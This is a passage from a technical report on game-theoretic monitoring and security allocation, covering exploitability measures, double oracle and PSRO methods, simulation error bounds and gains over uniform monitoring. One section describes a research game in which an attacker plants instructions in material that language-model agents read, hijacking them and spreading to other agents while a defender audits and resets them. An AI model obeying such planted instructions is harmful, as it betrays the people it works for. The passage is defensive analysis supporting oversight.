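| Always strikes 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |

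The first attacker expects 4.5 against this defence. He could gain 0.5 by always striking the top target, which would give him 5, and the defender could gain 0.75 by cutting her loss to 3.75. In a zero-sum game, NashConv is the defender's gap plus the attacker's shortfall from optimal play. It therefore equals her gap if he plays optimally and exceeds it otherwise. The larger of the two gains can be smaller than her gap, as in the first row, but it is always at least half her gap.

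In a general-sum game, a pair of strategies can have zero exploitability and still give the defender much less than her best commitment would. In the earlier game where one monitor had to cover either A and B or C and D, all three measures are zero at the Nash equilibrium, which gives her −2. Her best commitment gives her 9.5, so her Nash strategy has a gap of 11.5.

*Regret* depends on the attacks that actually happened. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) defines it as a player's total loss over the rounds so far minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Suppose the attacker has struck the target worth 1 in each of the last 100 rounds. A monitor that watched that target every time has no regret, but its worst-case loss is 10 and its gap is 6.25. The optimal allocation never watches that target, so its regret is 100 and its gap is zero.

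When both sides are learning, the NashConv of their average strategies is at most the sum of their average regrets per round, so if both regrets shrink towards zero, the defender's gap does too. Low regret for the defender alone does not guarantee a small gap, because her past opponents may have attacked badly.

Detection rate, the share of attacks that the defender catches, can rank policies in the wrong order. A monitor fixed on the top target catches none of the best-responding attackers, while uniform monitoring catches a quarter of them, but the fixed monitor has the smaller gap because the attacks that get through do less damage. Proportional coverage catches half, yet it loses more than the optimal allocation, which may catch only 37.5% if the attacker always picks the target worth 6. Testing with random attacks would be even less informative, because an attack on a target picked at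 random from the four has a 25% chance of detection under every policy in the table, since the coverage probabilities always add up to 1.

### Finding the optimum in a large game

With four targets, L(x) is the largest of four numbers, and L* takes a few lines of algebra. But in a computer network, an attack may be a long sequence of steps, each depending on what the attacker has seen so far, and the defender's policy may be just as complicated. For a sense of scale, Timbers and colleagues say that an exact calculation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and hopeless for the no-limit game, which has about 10^160.

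The *double oracle* method, which dates from 2003, avoids listing all the strategies by adding them gradually for both sides, as the solver described earlier does with the defender's placements. An "oracle" here is any routine that finds a best response. The method starts with a few strategies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the small game that contains only the strategies collected so far.
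2. For each side, find the best response in the full game to the other side's equilibrium strategy.
3. Add these responses to the collection. Stop when neither improves on the equilibrium.

Suppose the defender in the four-target example begins with only "watch 10" and the attacker with only "strike 10". She loses nothing in this small game. The attacker's best response in the full game is to strike the target worth 6, so the method adds that attack. In the next small game he always strikes 6, so the method adds her best response, which is to watch 6. With two strategies each, she watches 10 with probability 0.625 and 6 with probability 0.375 at equilibrium, for a loss of 3.75. Striking the target worth 3 would earn him only 3, and watching it would not help her, so the method stops. It has found the optimum of the full game using two of the four placements and two of the four attacks.

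Each round of the method also gives an upper and a lower bound on the optimal loss, L*. L* is at most the worst-case loss of the defender's current mixture in the full game, and at least the amount the attacker's current mixture is guaranteed to earn whatever the defender does. The bounds are 6 and 0 in the first round, and both are 3.75 in the last. They hold only if the oracle searches the full game. Within the first small game, the defender's gap appears to be zero, although her true worst-case loss is 6.

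Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, but it may have to collect every strategy first. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games with hidden information in which the number of rounds grows exponentially. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that exploitability in the full game can rise from round to round until the final one, so a defender who runs out of time should use the least exploitable mixture she has found, which may not be the latest.

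*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) extend double oracle to games in which even a single best response is too hard to compute. PSRO replaces the exact oracle with an approximate one, typically a neural network that learns by trial and error, and estimates the payoffs by simulation. It can also train new strategies against mixtures other than the equilibrium of the small game, such as a blend of that equilibrium with a uniform mixture. This addresses overfitting, since an early equilibrium rests on very few strategies and the best response to it may be useless against anything else. Bighashdel and colleagues list several uses of PSRO in security games.

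Some versions never solve the small game exactly. *Online double oracle* slightly adjusts the weight of each collected strategy after every round, according to how well that strategy has done. When it adds a new strategy, it resets all the weights to equal. Wang and colleagues instead give the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been included from the start. This takes only one calculation, because in these games a strategy's total payoff over past rounds is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy.

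They prove that exploitability shrinks in proportion to √(k/T), where T is the number of rounds and k is the number of strategies collected by whichever side has more. The corresponding rate for online double oracle is √(k ln k / T). The proof assumes that the cost of adding strategies grows no faster than k, which their measurements support but do not prove. The bound also covers only the strategies discovered so far, so a defence could meet it and still be highly vulnerable to an attack that the oracle never found.

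### Training an attacker

An analyst can measure a particular defence by holding it fixed and training an attacker against it. With the defence fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary single-learner problem. The trained attacker's gain is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since the best attack must do at least as well. Suppose an attacker trained against uniform monitoring in the four-target example never tries the top target and settles on the one worth 6. The measured loss would be 4.5 and the estimated gap 0.75, when the true figures are 7.5 and 3.75.

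Timbers and colleagues tested how much a learned attacker misses, using games for which they knew the exact answer. Their attacker combines learning with a search through possible continuations. They tested it in Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, against a player who acts at random. When the attacker stored a separate value for every situation, it recovered 99.6% of that player's true NashConv. With a neural network, which a large game would require, it recovered 86%.

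They then compared the learned attacker with *local best response*, an older method that looks only a little way ahead and uses a hand-written rule to value a poker hand. In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, the learned attacker won 69% of the winnings available against a player who always calls, and local best response won 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker won 99% and local best response 65%. The rule in local best response happens to suit an opponent who always calls. An analyst who does not know the true exploitability should therefore run several kinds of attacker and keep the highest result, which is still a lower bound.

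Giving the attacker more options doesn't guarantee a better attack. Timbers and colleagues found that local best response did better with a short list of bet sizes than with a longer list that included all of them. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a pair of strategies that no available search has improved on.

Training an attacker against a defence reveals more of its weaknesses than playing it against a strong general opponent. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues tested a learning program trained for 100,000 games. A near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per game against it, while an attacker trained against the program reached an approximate NashConv of 4.46, or about 2.2 per seat. A good general strategy is designed to be safe against every opponent, so it does not exploit most of a particular opponent's weaknesses.

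The gap also does not measure how hard the best attack is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that always resigns have the same exploitability. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. A large amount should reassure a defender only if her real attackers won't search as hard, and an obscure attack is no longer hard to find once somebody has published it.

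### Bounding the loss from above

To show that a defence is good, the defender needs an *upper bound* on her worst-case loss that covers even the attacks nobody has found. The most direct way to get one is to calculate the attacker's exact best response, by checking every attack or by working backwards from the end of the game. Both methods are practical only in small games or in games whose structure allows a shortcut, such as the basic security game, which has one attack per target.

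Another way to get an upper bound is to calculate the best response of an attacker who is stronger than the real one. In the four-target example with uniform monitoring, an attacker who could see where the monitor was would strike the top target when it was unmonitored, which is three quarters of the time, and the second target otherwise. He would gain 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. The real attacker cannot gain more than this, but the bound is loose, since he gains 7.5. Timbers and colleagues keep their search from using hidden information because a player who had it would do better than a true best response. An upper bound from a stronger attacker requires an exact solution for that attacker, since training him would again give only a lower bound on what he could gain.

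An upper bound on the gap also needs a lower bound on L*, which any attacker strategy provides. If the attacker strikes the top two targets with equal probability, he gains at least 3 whatever the defender does, so L* is at least 3. Since uniform monitoring loses at most 9, its gap is at most 6. A lower bound on the gap needs a successful attack on the defence, which bounds its loss from below, and an allocation with a known maximum loss, which bounds L* from above. One-sided bounds on two defences generally don't settle which is better.

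### Payoffs estimated by simulation

So far each payoff has been exact. In a simulated network, the payoff for a pair of policies is an average over a limited number of runs, so it contains errors. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, then in an equilibrium of the estimated game no player can gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching strategy.

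The factor of two arises because a player's own strategy may look better than it is by up to ε, while the alternative may look worse than it is by up to ε. Similarly, in a zero-sum game, an allocation that is optimal in the estimated game has a true gap of at most 2ε. Its true worst-case loss is at most ε above its estimated worst-case loss, which is at most ε above the true optimum.

General-sum games offer less protection against errors in the estimated payoffs. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) shows that accurate payoff estimates let an analyst approximate a game's equilibria but not all of its properties. The total payoff in the worst equilibrium, for example, can be arbitrarily far from the estimate. A small payoff error can also sharply change the value of a commitment. In the game with the paired targets, the defender's best commitment leaves the attacker indifferent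 between A and B. She gets 9.5 if he strikes A and −2.5 if he strikes B, and even the smallest error about his payoffs could determine which target he strikes.

The 2ε bound is also wasteful, because one bad estimate anywhere makes it large. Lanier and colleagues replace the largest error with a weighted average. Let e_ij be the error in the defender's payoff when she uses strategy i against attack j, and let q_j be the probability of attack j in the attacker's equilibrium strategy. If the solver has found an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, then what she could truly gain by switching is at most

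2 × max_i Σ_j q_j |e_ij|

The probabilities add to 1, so this bound is never larger than the old one. An attack the attacker never uses has q_j = 0, so errors about it do not affect the bound. The attacker has a matching bound, with weights taken from the defender's strategy.

Because of the matching bound, "unused" must be defined carefully. The four-target game has 16 payoffs, one for each pair of placement and attack, and its equilibrium uses two placements and two attacks. Neither player can switch alone and reach the pair in which the defender watches the target worth 3 and the attacker strikes the target worth 1, so even a large error in that payoff cannot create an incentive to switch. An error can create one when the defender watches the top target and the attacker strikes the target worth 3, because the defender already uses that placement in equilibrium. If the attacker's true gain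 there were 5 instead of 3, he could expect 0.625 × 5 + 0.375 × 3 = 4.25 from switching to that attack, which is more than his equilibrium gain of 3.75.

An unused attack therefore still needs testing against the defences in use, and likewise for unused defences. With n_D defender strategies, of which the equilibrium uses s_D, and n_A attacker strategies, of which it uses s_A, the number of payoffs that matter is

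n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

This comes to 12 of the 16. The saving is larger when an equilibrium uses only a few of many strategies.

Lanier and colleagues also give a sharper version of their bound that accounts for the direction of each error. Only underestimates of an alternative strategy and overestimates of the strategies in use can do harm, and these may partly cancel. In 240 test runs on three games with 21 strategies a side, the old bound exceeded the true exploitability by average factors of 22.7, 20.0 and 11.7. Weighting alone reduced these factors to 11.1, 7.2 and 4.3, and the sharper version reduced them to 5.8, 3.4 and 2.0. The reported four- to sixfold improvement comes from the sharper version, while weighting alone gives a two- to threefold improvement.

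A defender cannot use either bound to certify a real system, because both include the errors, which nobody can calculate without the true payoffs. The paper's conclusion claims that the bounds do not require the true payoffs, but its analysis section describes them as diagnostics for games where the true payoffs are known, and the formulas support the analysis section.

Lanier and colleagues offer one certificate that uses only simulated data. They compute it by assuming that every unsimulated payoff is the highest possible for the player who might switch, then adding an allowance for random noise. The certificate held in all 48 test runs, but it was very loose. On a scale where 1 is the full range of payoffs, it averaged about 0.94 in two of the games and 0.52 in the third, while the average true exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. With four simulation runs per payoff, the allowance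 for noise alone is 0.48. In the two games where only 80 of the 441 payoffs matter, they calculate that a certificate of 0.10 would take 8,080 runs and one of 0.05 would take 32,640, about 18 times as many as simulating every payoff in the table four times. Even then, the certificate would cover only the strategies in the table.

### Choosing which payoffs to simulate

An analyst can save simulation time by predicting any payoffs that hardly matter. Lanier and colleagues' method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, trains a small group of neural networks on all the payoffs simulated so far and fills in the rest with their predictions. It chooses the next payoff to simulate by multiplying how much the likely equilibria use the payoff's two strategies by how much the networks' predictions of it differ.

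It also makes some choices at random. The networks receive only a short description of each policy, such as its behaviour in a sample of situations. A dangerous attack can match a harmless one in all of those situations and differ elsewhere. Lanier and colleagues prove that any fixed rule that uses only such descriptions and past results can miss the dangerous attack.

They tested the method inside PSRO over 12 rounds, with a budget of 5% of the payoff table per round. In an artificial game whose payoffs follow a simple pattern, exploitability fell to 0.024, compared with 0.113 when they picked the payoffs to simulate uniformly at random and used a flat guess for the rest. (Uniform here describes how they sampled payoffs, not how a defender monitors targets.) Simulating every payoff took three times as many runs and gave 0.036, which was not significantly different from the method's 0.024.

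In Colonel Blotto, where two commanders divide their soldiers between battlefields, the method reached an exploitability gap of 0.082. Random picking did worse, at 0.293, and simulating everything did better, at 0.045. The game's equilibrium used 12 of the 21 strategies on each side, so 82% of the payoffs mattered and few simulations could be skipped.

The same researchers built a game about a network of language-model agents that pass each other work and use software tools. The attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the agent pursues his goal, often while still finishing its legitimate task. An agent under his control can pass the instructions on to others. The defender can audit an agent, give it fresh instructions, reset it or cut it off from the network. Her audits are unreliable. The attacker cannot see resets, so he has to probe to find out which agents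 he still controls. The game is general-sum because his gain from a hijacked goal need not equal her loss.

The test used seven policies for each side and began with 36 of the 49 payoffs already simulated. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more payoff, while a version that chose payoffs at random needed four. The neural networks predicted the 13 missing payoffs worse than a plain average did, so the researchers used a simpler model that gives each policy an overall strength. In a third cyber-defence simulator, noise obscured the differences between payoffs, and every method that simulated any payoffs did about equally well. Lanier and colleagues calculated exploitability for the language-model network exactly from the full table of 49 payoffs, so the result holds for the seven attacker policies in the table but doesn't show how the defence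 would do against an eighth.

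## What determines the gain over uniform monitoring

Uniform monitoring loses (1 − m/n) v_max, where v_max is the highest target value. The best allocation also exploits the other values, so the gain depends on how far they fall below the highest. When the budget is large enough to give every target some coverage, levelling the targets gives an optimal loss of

L* = (n − m) / Σ(1/v_i) = (1 − m/n) H

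where H is the *harmonic mean* of the values, which is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Dividing the uniform loss by this cancels the budget:

uniform loss / optimal loss = v_max / H

In the four-target example, the reciprocals of 10, 6, 3 and 1 add up to 1.6, so H is 2.5. With enough monitors to cover all four targets, uniform monitoring therefore loses four times as much as the best allocation. If all the values are equal, H equals v_max and there is no gain.

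The harmonic mean is closer to the small values than the ordinary average is, so one low-value target can change the ratio greatly. If the last target were worth 0.1 instead of 1, the ratio would rise from 4 to 26.5. But the defender would need about 2.9 monitors before covering that target was worthwhile, compared with 2.4 in the original example.

With a smaller budget, she leaves the cheapest targets uncovered. If she covers k of them, with harmonic mean H_k, the ratio is

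(v_max / H_k) × (1 − m/n) / (1 − m/k)

The first factor reflects how much the targets she covers differ in value, and the second reflects the monitoring time she saves by ignoring the rest. With one monitor she covers the targets worth 10 and 6, whose harmonic mean is 7.5, so the ratio is 1.33 × 1.5 = 2.

Because of the second factor, the gain also depends on how many unimportant targets are on the list. Adding six worthless targets to the example raises the loss under uniform monitoring from 7.5 to 9 but leaves the optimal loss at 3.75, so the gain rises from 3.75 to 5.25.

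When monitors are scarce, the gain depends mostly on how many targets are worth nearly as much as the most valuable one. With a single monitor and target values of 10, 10, 10 and 1, the gain is only 0.83. With values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, it rises to 6.53, because the monitor can spend 90% of its time on the most valuable target.

### Difference, ratio and equivalent budget

The gain over uniform is a difference between two losses. It can also be expressed as a ratio, or as an *equivalent budget*, the number of monitors that uniform monitoring would need to match the best allocation. Setting (1 − m′/n) v_max equal to L* gives an equivalent budget of

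m′ = n (1 − L*/v_max)

| Monitors | Uniform loss | Optimal loss | Difference | Ratio | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.88 | 4 | 3.75 |

In a game of this form, the ratio never falls as monitors are added, but the difference first rises and then falls. A report that gave only one of them could therefore make the advantage appear to grow or to shrink. Each additional monitor reduces the uniform loss by 2.5. Under the best allocation, the loss falls by 10 per monitor while only the top target needs coverage, by 3.75 once two targets need it, and by 1.67 once three do. The difference is therefore largest, at 4, when the third target is about to need coverage. This happens at 1.2 monitors, which could mean one full-time monitor and another that works one shift in five.

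The equivalent budget is probably the most useful of the three measures for a defender deciding whether to hire more staff or improve the schedule. If she has judged the values correctly, one well-placed monitor limits the loss as much as two and a half monitors would under uniform monitoring. A monitor that works a quarter of the time, always on the top target, limits the loss to 7.5, the same as a full-time monitor under uniform monitoring.

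The ratio can exaggerate small differences. Cutting a loss from 0.04 to 0.01 gives the same ratio as cutting it from 2.5 to 0.625, but the defender may reasonably not care about the first reduction.

### Weak detectors

Suppose a monitor catches an attack on its target with probability q, rather than always, as assumed so far. The attacker then gains (1 − q x_i) v_i on average from attacking target i, and the levelling method works as if the budget were qm instead of m, as long as no target needs a coverage probability above 1.

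If a monitor catches half the attacks on the target it watches, a defender with one monitor loses (1 − 0.5 × 0.25) × 10 = 8.75 under uniform monitoring. The best allocation loses 5.625, with coverage of 0.875 on the target worth 10 and 0.125 on the target worth 6. Compared with a perfect monitor, the difference between the two losses falls from 3.75 to 3.125 and their ratio from 2 to 1.56. But the equivalent budget rises from 2.5 to 3.5, because the extra monitors that a uniform policy would need also catch only half the attacks.

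The best allocation soon stops improving as weak monitors are added. Even if one watches the top target all the time, half the attacks there get through, so the loss cannot fall below 5. The defender reaches this limit with 1.33 monitors, one on the top target and a third of one on the second target. Uniform monitoring keeps improving after that, losing 7.5 with two weak monitors, 6.25 with three and 5 with four, when the gain falls to zero.

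The limit is lower if two monitors can watch the same target and detect attacks independently, since together they catch 75% of attacks. With two weak monitors, the defender's best plan is to put both on the top target 36% of the time and one on each of the top two targets the rest of the time, which reduces the loss from 5 to 4.09.

### When detection is not proportional to effort

The second monitor at a target adds less detection than the first, 25 percentage points rather than 50, and such diminishing returns favour spreading effort out. Suppose the defender in the four-target example can divide one monitor's effort between targets, and a share s of the effort catches attacks with probability √s, so a quarter of the effort catches half of them. The defender then loses 5 with an even split and 2.35 with the best split, which covers three targets instead of two because a little effort at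 a new target catches many attacks. The gain of 2.65 is smaller than the 3.75 gained when detection is proportional to effort, although the ratio of the even split's loss to the best split's is slightly higher.

With increasing returns, spreading effort across targets can waste most of it. If the chance of detection is s², where s is the share of effort a target receives, a quarter of the effort catches only one attack in 16. An even split then loses 9.375, and the best fixed split loses 5.38. The defender does better to draw one target at random and give it all the effort, which loses 7.5 if the four targets are equally likely to be drawn and 3.75, as before, with the best probabilities. A trial with divisible effort should therefore specify whether "uniform" means an even split or an equal chance of receiving all the effort.

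In *The Price of Covertness*, Hu, Jin and Yang (2026) study a game in which an underwater vehicle tries to reach its destination through uncertain currents while giving away as little evidence of its presence as possible. A defender divides a fixed amount of sensing among several sites. The vehicle knows the probability of each allocation, but not which one the defender has drawn. Sensing has increasing returns in their model, so each extra unit at a site adds more evidence than the last. They prove that instead of using a fixed split, the defender can always do at least as well by putting all the sensing at one randomly chosen site, with probabilities that keep the average allocation the same.

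In the two-site simulation, the best fixed split guaranteed the defender 1.79 units of evidence, and the best random choice guaranteed 2.40, about 34% more. That improvement comes from randomising and is not a gain over uniform randomisation. The best probabilities were nearly equal, at 53% and 47%. Because the guaranteed evidence is a concave function of the probability and is never negative, equal probabilities must guarantee at least 0.5/0.53 of the maximum, or about 2.26. Weighting the two sites could therefore have added at most about 6%.

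### Monitors that overlap

A monitor at one target may also detect attacks on others. Two cameras can cover the same doorway, and a monitor reading one AI agent's messages may see it repeat what another agent told it. This overlap can make the gain over uniform monitoring larger or smaller, depending on which targets it connects. The table shows the four-target example with one perfect monitor. "Linked" means that a monitor at either target catches attacks on both. "Uniform" here means placing the monitor at each target with equal probability, which no longer gives the targets equal coverage.

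| Overlap | Uniform loss | Optimal loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 and 6 linked | 5 | 2.31 | 2.69 |
| 10 and 1 linked | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| A monitor at 1 catches attacks everywhere | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Linking the targets worth 10 and 1 helps only the uniform policy. The quarter of its time that it used to waste on the least valuable target now protects the most valuable one. In the last row, the least valuable target is the best place for the monitor, but a defender who looked only at the values would never put it there.

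Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira, in *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, analyse overlap in systems such as power grids, where each part continually adjusts to its neighbours. An attacker who feeds false data into one part disturbs the others too, so a monitor elsewhere may detect the attack. The attacker tries to cause the most disruption while keeping the signal at every monitored part below the alarm threshold. To find the best monitor, the defender has to calculate how much damage the attacker could do for each combination of monitored and attacked parts, and this calculation soon becomes slow.

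### How much simple rules capture

A defender may be able to get most of the gain without calculating the optimum. This table gives the share of the available gain that each of two rules achieves in the four-target example, without overlap. When proportional coverage of a target would exceed 1, the excess goes to the remaining targets in proportion to their values.

| Rule | 1 monitor | 2 monitors | 3 monitors |
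|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch the most valuable targets | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Cover in proportion to value | 67% | 78% | 93% |

With one monitor, tossing a coin between the two most valuable targets also captures 67%. The defender needs to know only which two targets those are, not how much they are worth. But a rule that works on one list may fail on another, so researchers also look for guarantees.

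Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024), in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, prove such guarantees for a game about fraud. An administrator sends a limited number of officers to various locations, where people decide whether to cheat. These people don't choose a target, as the attacker in the earlier games does. Each stays in one place and cheats if it pays. If cheating is worth d, the fine is k, and an officer is present with probability σ and prevents the cheating, a person expects to gain

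(1 − σ) d − σ k

When σ is below d/(d + k), officers prevent fraud only where they are present. Once σ reaches that threshold, cheating is no longer profitable, so everyone at the location stops.

Such a threshold can produce a large gain even when all the locations are identical. Suppose one officer covers eleven locations, cheating is worth $5, and the fine is $45, so the threshold is 0.1. Uniform monitoring covers each location with probability 1/11, or about 0.09, which is too low to deter anyone, so the officer prevents only 9% of the fraud. Covering ten of the locations with probability 0.1 each and ignoring the eleventh prevents 91%. But uniform monitoring would deter everyone with 1.1 officers, so an extra tenth of an officer would eliminate this gain.

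When the locations differ, choosing which ones to deter is like packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit, and Jalota and colleagues prove that finding the optimum is NP-hard. Their greedy rule ranks locations by benefit per unit of coverage needed and covers them in that order until too little coverage remains for the next one. It then compares this plan with putting all the coverage on the single best location and keeps the better of the two.

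This rule always achieves at least half the optimal benefit. The locations already funded and the next one on the list are together worth at least as much as the optimum, so one of these two parts must be worth at least half of it. With one extra officer, the rule does at least as well as the optimum without that officer, because no location needs more than one officer and the next one on the list now fits. Using the optimal allocation instead of this rule is therefore worth at most one extra officer, which is a small addition to a large force but doubles a force of one.

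Neither guarantee ensures a gain over uniform monitoring. Half the optimal benefit could be less than the benefit of uniform monitoring. In the four-target example, the best allocation reduces the loss by 6.25, from 10 to 3.75. A rule with half that benefit would lose 6.875, only slightly less than the 7.5 lost under uniform monitoring.

Jalota and colleagues also simulated parking enforcement at Stanford University, using seven months of records from nine car parks and the actual fine of $45. The aim was to raise income from parking permits. They compared a version of the greedy rule with the university's existing patrols and with uniform random patrols, under two models of driver behavior.

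In the first model, some drivers always buy a permit, and the others buy one only if the expected fine makes it worthwhile. When no drivers always bought a permit, the greedy rule earned nearly twice as much as the existing patrols, which did little better than uniform ones. The second model used the number of parking tickets at each car park to estimate how drivers respond. In that model, the greedy rule earned 98.7% of the possible permit income. This was about $300,000 (2%) a year more than the existing patrols earned, and the existing patrols clearly beat uniform ones.

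The large gain therefore depended on drivers who calculate, and the ticket data suggest that most Stanford drivers buy permits anyway. A greedy plan designed for drivers who all calculate did worse than the existing patrols when the ticket rate was low. The evidence for the second model is also weak, because the model fits each response curve to a single data point and nobody tested the plan in the car parks.

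For networks with overlap, Nguyen and colleagues tested rules based on *centrality*, which measures how well connected a part of a network is. One rule picks the part with the most connections, and another picks the part with the shortest average distance to the rest. A third picks the part with the highest *betweenness*, meaning the one that lies most often on the shortest path between two others. A combined rule compares how much damage an attacker could do under each of these three choices and picks the one that limits it most.

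The tests used 30 random networks for each of several sizes between 10 and 20 parts, with one monitor and an attacker who could strike one or two parts. In at least three quarters of cases, the betweenness and combined rules allowed less than 10% more damage than the best monitor in networks of 10 to 14 parts, and less than 15% more in networks of up to 20 parts. The single rules cut the computing time by about 90%, and the combined rule by about 70%.

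On a standard model of a power grid with 14 junctions, the rules chose junction 4, which allowed less than 2% more damage than the best choice, junction 2. But junction 8, which has only one line and is Nguyen and colleagues' example of a poor choice, allowed only 10% more damage than the best. Placing the monitor well may therefore have made little difference on this grid. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a monitor placed at random, so their results don't show how much of the gain over uniform monitoring the rules achieve. Their optimum is also the best *fixed* placement, which in the four-target example loses 6 rather than 3.75.

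### Random games and realistic ones

Games with random payoffs can make the gain over uniform monitoring look too large or too small. It looks too large when the two sides' stakes are independent, because with many targets the defender then loses very little under the best commitment. She loses much more under uniform monitoring, because the attacker strikes the target he values most, where her stake is only average. With 100 targets, one monitor and stakes drawn at random between 0 and 1, uniform monitoring loses her about 0.495 on average, and the best commitment avoids most of that loss.

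Random zero-sum games can instead understate the gain. If 100 targets have values of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, a defender with one monitor loses 0.99 under uniform monitoring and 0.87 under the best allocation. The gain is only 0.12 because many targets are worth nearly as much as the top one, so the monitor has to divide its time between 14 of them. The gain would be much larger if one target were worth far more than the rest, as in a city with one airport and 99 bus stops.

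For more realistic tests, Krever and colleagues built the GUARD benchmark from public data. In one of its games, rangers protect elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, with targets based on tracking-collar data. In another, police protect 23 pieces of infrastructure in Manhattan's Chinatown. The researchers computed the defender's best commitment in each game, then replaced the target values with random ones from the same range. The table gives the defender's loss in the benchmark's own units.

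| Game | Realistic values | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants, one target per patrol | 0.390 | 0.298 |
| Chinatown, one target per patrol | 0.429 | 0.214 |
| Elephants, several targets per patrol | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| Chinatown, several targets per patrol | 0.408 | 0.013 |

Random values made the defender's task look easier in the first, second and fourth games, and harder in the third. The fourth became far too easy. The defender's best strategy there used a single placement, compared with 14 under realistic values, so the random version hardly tests an allocation method. Random games therefore often understate the optimal loss, but how much they misstate the gain is unknown because Krever and colleagues did not calculate the loss under uniform monitoring.

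Even with realistic data, the gain depends on how the modeler turns the data into target values. For infrastructure, GUARD multiplies a weight for the type of site by the logarithm of the nearby population, raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, a clinic near 10,000 people is worth only twice as much as a clinic near 100. If half the targets were of each kind and the budget were large enough for the best allocation to give every target some monitoring, the loss under uniform monitoring would be 1.5 times the loss under the best allocation. It would be about 50 times as large if value were proportional to population.

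## What the attacker knows and how it adapts

Most of the losses so far were calculated for an attacker who knows how likely each target is to have a monitor, but not where the monitors are when he strikes. Real attackers may know less or more than this, and some change their plans partway through an attack.

The least informed attacker ignores the defence and strikes a target at random. The best informed attacker sees where the monitors have actually been placed and strikes the most valuable target without one. The table gives the defender's expected loss in the example with one monitor and four targets worth 10, 6, 3 and 1.

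| Policy | Random attacker | Attacker who knows the probabilities | Attacker who sees the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.75 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Always watch the top target | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Proportional to value | 3.18 | 5 | 8 |
| Stackelberg optimum | 2.88 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

The Stackelberg optimum is the best policy only against the attacker who knows the probabilities (middle column). Against the other two, the defender does better by always monitoring the top target. When attacks are random, coverage saves the most where the value is highest. An attacker who sees the placement gains 6 if the monitor is on the top target and 10 if it is anywhere else, so his average gain is 10 − 4x, where x is the top target's coverage. Randomising therefore helps the defender only while the placement stays hidden. Uniform monitoring is the worst policy against all three attackers, and the optimum's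 gain over it ranges from 0.88 against the random attacker to 3.75 against the one who knows the probabilities.

A defender may not know whether the attacker can see where she has placed the monitor. Suppose he sees the placement with probability s and otherwise knows only the probabilities she used to choose it. Her expected loss is then 3.75 + 3.75s under the Stackelberg optimum and 6 with a fixed monitor, so the two break even at s = 0.6. No allocation in between beats the better of the two. Randomising is therefore the better choice unless she thinks he will see the placement more than 60% of the time.

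The last column assumes that the attacker has to strike on the day he looks. If he can wait for a day when the top target has no monitor, he takes 10 under any policy that ever leaves it unmonitored. If the defender follows the Stackelberg optimum and draws a new assignment of monitors each day, the attacker would wait less than three days on average.

Seeing the monitors helps an attacker less when an attack takes time. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) contrast their model of instantaneous attacks with patrolling games, in which a guard may return before the attacker has finished. The defender's main task in patrolling games is to keep the time between visits to each target short.

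### The case for assuming that he knows the probabilities

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, call it standard to assume that the attacker knows the monitoring probabilities but not the placement. The main argument for this assumption is caution, because in a zero-sum game a less informed attacker cannot cause more than the worst-case loss on average. A defender who plans for the informed attacker is therefore also safe against less informed ones. The probabilities are also harder to hide than the placement because they stay the same from day to day.

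Critics can object that surveillance is expensive, risky and imprecise. If an attacker checks the top target once a day while the defender uses the Stackelberg optimum, which covers that target 62.5% of the time, his estimate of the coverage will have a standard error of about nine percentage points after a month and about five after a hundred days. He also has to watch the other targets.

This objection does little to support uniform monitoring. An attacker who does no surveillance and attacks the most valuable target gains 7.5 against it, as much as one who knows the probabilities. Knowing the probabilities doesn't increase his gain under proportional coverage or the optimal allocation either. Only the fixed monitor does better against an uninformed attacker, because he attacks the target it always watches and gains nothing. But he would learn to attack elsewhere after a few visits.

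When the game is not zero-sum, the standard assumption can be optimistic instead of cautious. In the earlier game with paired targets, the defender's best commitment works only if the attacker has seen it, so she would benefit from publishing her probabilities.

### When part of the placement leaks

An attacker may learn whether one target is guarded without learning about the rest. He might notice a checkpoint as he approaches, or have help from an insider. Xu and colleagues model this as a leak from a single target because, they argue, watching in real time takes a lot of resources. In one version of the model, each target has a given probability of being the one that leaks. In the other, the attacker chooses a target to watch and sometimes finds out whether it is guarded.

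Their example is a zero-sum game with four targets and two monitors. The defender gains 1 for catching an attack at A or B and loses 2 for missing one. At C or D, she gains 2 for a catch and loses 1 for a miss. Without leaks, she does best by covering A and B with probability 2/3 each and C and D with probability 1/3 each, which gives her an expected payoff of 0 wherever the attacker strikes. The table shows what happens if he always learns whether A has a monitor. The row for uniform monitoring is not part of their example and was added for this report.

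| Defender's mixed strategy | Payoff without a leak | Payoff with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every pair of targets equally likely | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| A and B together (2/3), or C and D together (1/3) | 0 | −1.33 |
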